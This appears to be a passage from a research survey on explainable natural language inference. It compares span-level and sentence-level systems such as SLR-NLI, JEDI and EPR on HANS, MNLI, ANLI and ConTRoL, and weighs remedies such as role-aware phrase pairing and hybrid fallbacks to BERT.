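- Hypothesis: "The doctor in the hall on Monday paid the actor."

The hypothesis has four basic spans, and SLR-NLI combines at most three. The premise supports "the doctor in the hall on Monday". It also supports "in the hall on Monday paid the actor", because the nurse paid the actor there that day. No span contains both the doctor and the payment to the actor, so SLR-NLI predicts entailment even if it labels every span correctly.

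Splitting a hypothesis into complete sentences can lose a connection in the same way. Srikanth and Rudinger give the example "The man and woman are going to a movie in the city". Their language model's list of claims includes that they are going to a movie and that they are going to the city, but not that the movie is in the city. If they drove into the city and then out to a suburb for the movie, every claim on the list would be true and the hypothesis false. Srikanth and Rudinger checked 50 lists and found only this one incomplete, so the problem seems to be rare in SNLI's short hypotheses.

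### HANS and the size of the unit

Stacey and colleagues tested SLR-NLI on HANS after training it on very little data. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training data | SLR-NLI | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 SNLI examples | 49.99 | 50.31 |
| 1,000 SNLI examples | 50.00 | 50.27 |
| 100 SICK examples | 50.73 | 49.95 |
| 1,000 SICK examples | 50.61 | 53.22 |

(The SNLI rows are for the variant that also trains on human highlights.)

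A model can score near 50% on HANS and still be strongly biased, because half the pairs are entailments and a model that always predicts entailment scores exactly 50%. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT on all of MNLI and got 52%. Their models predicted entailment for 94.7% of the pairs, which works out to about 97% of the entailments correct and 7% of the non-entailments. Stacey and colleagues don't report separate scores for entailments and non-entailments, so SLR-NLI may have been answering at random or may have given nearly every pair the same label.

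JEDI's results are more informative because Popovič and Färber trained it on the full ANLI dataset and compared units of different sizes. The table is for DeBERTa-large.

| System | What it labels | ANLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level model | single words of the premise | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| JEDI | spans of the premise | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| JEDI variant | sentences of the premise | 67.9% | 83.1% |
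| Plain DeBERTa | nothing | 68.1% | 79.1% |

The token-level model marks each premise word as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or neither, and the sentence label follows from the marked words. It does as well as JEDI on ANLI but scores only 33% on HANS, much worse than guessing. That score means it got at least a third of the entailments and at least a third of the non-entailments wrong, so a bias towards predicting entailment can't fully explain it. JEDI scores 73.3% even without its whole-input classifier, so the classifier doesn't account for the gap between the two models. The order is the same with DeBERTa-base, where the token-level model scores 31.6%, JEDI without the classifier 75.0% and full JEDI 80.6%.

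A HANS premise is only one sentence long, so the sentence-level version judges the whole premise at once. Its score of 83.1% therefore doesn't measure how well the labels of several parts can be combined, and it doesn't show that sentences are the best unit.

The four-point lead over plain DeBERTa may also be due to chance. Popovič and Färber tested one trained model of each kind on HANS, where scores vary a lot between training runs. *UNMASK*, a paper on training models to rely less on misleading cues, reports a standard deviation of about four points over three runs of BERT. The gap of more than 40 points between words and spans is far too large to come from this variation.

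Dividing sentences into spans seems to lower JEDI's accuracy on HANS. The whole-input classifier alone scores 80.1%, three points more than the full system. The spans can change a prediction from entailment to neutral but never the reverse, so they can only correct errors on non-entailments and introduce errors on entailments. If both scores come from the same trained network, the spans must have introduced more errors than they corrected. We would expect such errors on a pair like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor", where the full premise is needed to establish entailment.

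A unit therefore has to contain all the words whose connection decides the label. For a swap of roles, these are the verb and both of its participants, which make up the whole of a short sentence. The explanation is then only that one sentence doesn't support the other, which the reader already knew from the sentence label.

### When the sentences share few phrases

Phrase alignment also explains little when two sentences have almost nothing in common. Wu and colleagues found this with neutral MNLI pairs, which their annotators labelled too inconsistently to use. Many of these pairs are neutral because the sentences are about different things, not because of any particular phrase.

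In preliminary experiments, a version of EPR trained on SNLI also gave unsatisfactory results on MNLI, though the EPR paper reports no figures. The paper attributes this to vocabulary, since EPR's classifier has to judge phrases from a new domain that it never saw in training. It suggests that an ordinary network may transfer better because it learns biased sentence patterns that also hold in the new dataset.

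Unfamiliar phrases are probably part of the problem, since SNLI's captions contain few abstract phrases like those in government reports. But Sentence-BERT should give an unfamiliar phrase a vector close to those of similar phrases in the classifier's training data, which ought to reduce the effect.

The pairing rule may also be a cause. EPR always pairs the two most similar phrases, even if they are unrelated. The resulting pairs usually make sense in captions of the same scene, but in MNLI the classifier would often have to label pairs such as a membership and a date. A single false contradiction is enough to decide the sentence label.

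SLR-NLI's results fit this second explanation. It classifies spans without pairing them, and it transferred to MNLI better than BERT did. After training on 100 SNLI examples, it scored 43.7% on mismatched MNLI against BERT's 34.6%, and its lead was similar with 1,000 examples. So classifying a sentence in parts doesn't in itself hinder transfer. However, the comparison with EPR doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because SLR-NLI also processes each span together with the premise, and these versions used human highlights.

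EPR reached 79.65% on MNLI after retraining there with the same pairing rule, but this does not rule out the pairing rule as a cause of the SNLI-trained version's errors on MNLI. The retrained version used global vectors, and on SNLI such a version lost only two points when its phrases were paired at random. It can evidently do without good pairs once it has learned the dataset's sentence patterns. A more direct test would apply the SNLI-trained EPR only to MNLI sentence pairs whose phrases are common in SNLI. If vocabulary is the main problem, accuracy should recover.

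### Word cues inside a span

Stacey and colleagues suggest that judging spans may reduce some biases, such as inferring a label from the length of the hypothesis or the share of overlapping words. But they accept that cue words such as "sleeping" may still influence the span labels.

Their results on the "hard" SNLI pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, support this caution.

| Training examples | System | All test pairs | Hard pairs | Gap |
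|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | BERT | 51.75 | 45.34 | 6.4 |
| 100 | SLR-NLI with highlights | 60.95 | 50.46 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | BERT | 73.90 | 59.25 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | SLR-NLI with highlights | 74.05 | 59.51 | 14.5 |

With 1,000 examples, the gap is nearly the same for both systems. With 100, SLR-NLI improves on the hard pairs but improves more on the others, so the gap grows. If judging spans had stopped the model from relying on cues in the hypothesis, the gap should have shrunk, but it is only a rough measure of this reliance.

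SLR-NLI's gender errors show how a learned association can end up in an explanation. When a premise mentioned a girl and "another person", the model could label the span "a man" as a contradiction, although the other person might be a man. It made the opposite error when it assumed that the tattooed basketball player was male. The right label for "a man" is neutral in both cases. A reader can object to the contradiction label but can't tell from it whether the detector reacted to "girl", to "man" or to something else.

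Other errors are harder to interpret. For a premise about a choir singing in a church, SLR-NLI predicted that "the church has cracks in the ceiling" was a contradiction, although the premise does not mention the ceiling. One could look for word cues by giving the detectors each span with an empty or unrelated premise. If a span still scored high for contradiction, its wording would explain the label.

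### Longer texts

Fixed rules become more error-prone as the number of spans grows. SLR-NLI expands n basic spans in a hypothesis to 3n − 3 by adding combinations, so four basic spans become nine and ten become 27. If each span of a true entailment independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of a wrong sentence label is about 9% with nine spans and 24% with 27. Overlapping spans tend to fail together, so the real increase is probably smaller.

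Popovič and Färber (2025) trained systems on ANLI and tested them on ConTRoL, a dataset that requires reasoning over longer passages. These are the results for DeBERTa-large.

| What the system labels | Accuracy on ConTRoL |
|---|---|
| Sentences of the premise (JEDI variant) | 57.6% |
| Nothing (plain DeBERTa) | 56.0% |
| Spans of the hypothesis (SLR-NLI) | 54.7% |
| Spans of the premise (JEDI) | 54.3% |
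| Generated facts (FGLR) | 52.7% |
| Single words of the premise | 46.3% |

The premises here contain several sentences, so this is better evidence for sentence-sized units than HANS is. Dividing the text into sentences didn't lower accuracy, but every finer division did. With DeBERTa-base, the sentence-level systems stayed within about a point of the plain model, while the finer ones lost four to five points. The test included only premises of fewer than 2,000 characters, so it doesn't cover long documents.

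Results in Huang (2026) hint at the same problem on the hypothesis side. Training a small DeBERTa on single facts improved its accuracy on hypotheses with two or three facts, but lowered it from 88% to 72% on those with four. Only 25 test hypotheses had four facts, so the drop amounts to four hypotheses.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use larger spans, which keep words that belong together in one unit. The sentence-level results suggest that larger spans preserve accuracy, but they make the explanation less precise. A reader who learns that a 30-word sentence contradicts the hypothesis still has to find the conflict in it.

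Pairing phrases by role would compare the person who pays in one sentence with the person who pays in the other. Jiang and colleagues masked attention by role, which repaired most errors caused by rearranged words. Just adding role information to a model's input is less effective. Min and colleagues tried this in several models with Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs that record who does what to whom.

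| Model | Input | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | text | 84% | 52% |
| BERT | text and graph written out as text | 83% | 47% |
| BERT | text and encoded graph | 84% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | text | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | text and graph | 75% | 87% |

With the graphs, BERT's HANS score hardly changed, but the model went from mostly predicting entailment to predicting non-entailment for about 87% of the pairs. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, gained five points on HANS and lost 16 on MNLI. Min and colleagues found that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording, which makes the model reject more hypotheses, including true ones. Jiang and colleagues' result probably differed because the masks forced the model to compare matching roles, whereas a graph in the input gives the model another way to learn a shortcut.

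Role-aware pairing also makes the explanation depend on a parser. If the parser mistakes who paid whom, the phrases may be paired wrongly even though every label is correct for its pair. Roles alone don't help with conditionals, with adding quantities such as two boys and three girls, or with deciding what "it" refers to.

The remaining option is to hand hard cases to a model that gives no explanations. Stacey and colleagues list results on SICK for one such hybrid, which applies logical rules first and uses BERT when the rules yield neither an entailment nor a contradiction. The rules alone score 77.2%, the hybrid 85.4% and BERT alone 85.5%. The hybrid is about as accurate as BERT and can justify some of its answers, provided that it marks which ones. But it can't justify its answers to the pairs the rules leave undecided, where an explanation would be most useful to a reader.

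The fallback model also needs checking. *UNMASK*'s training method raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading from 9.5% to 54.3%, while lowering its MNLI accuracy by about one point. The standard deviation across training runs was 19 points, so even a model trained this way may handle swapped roles well in one run and badly in the next.
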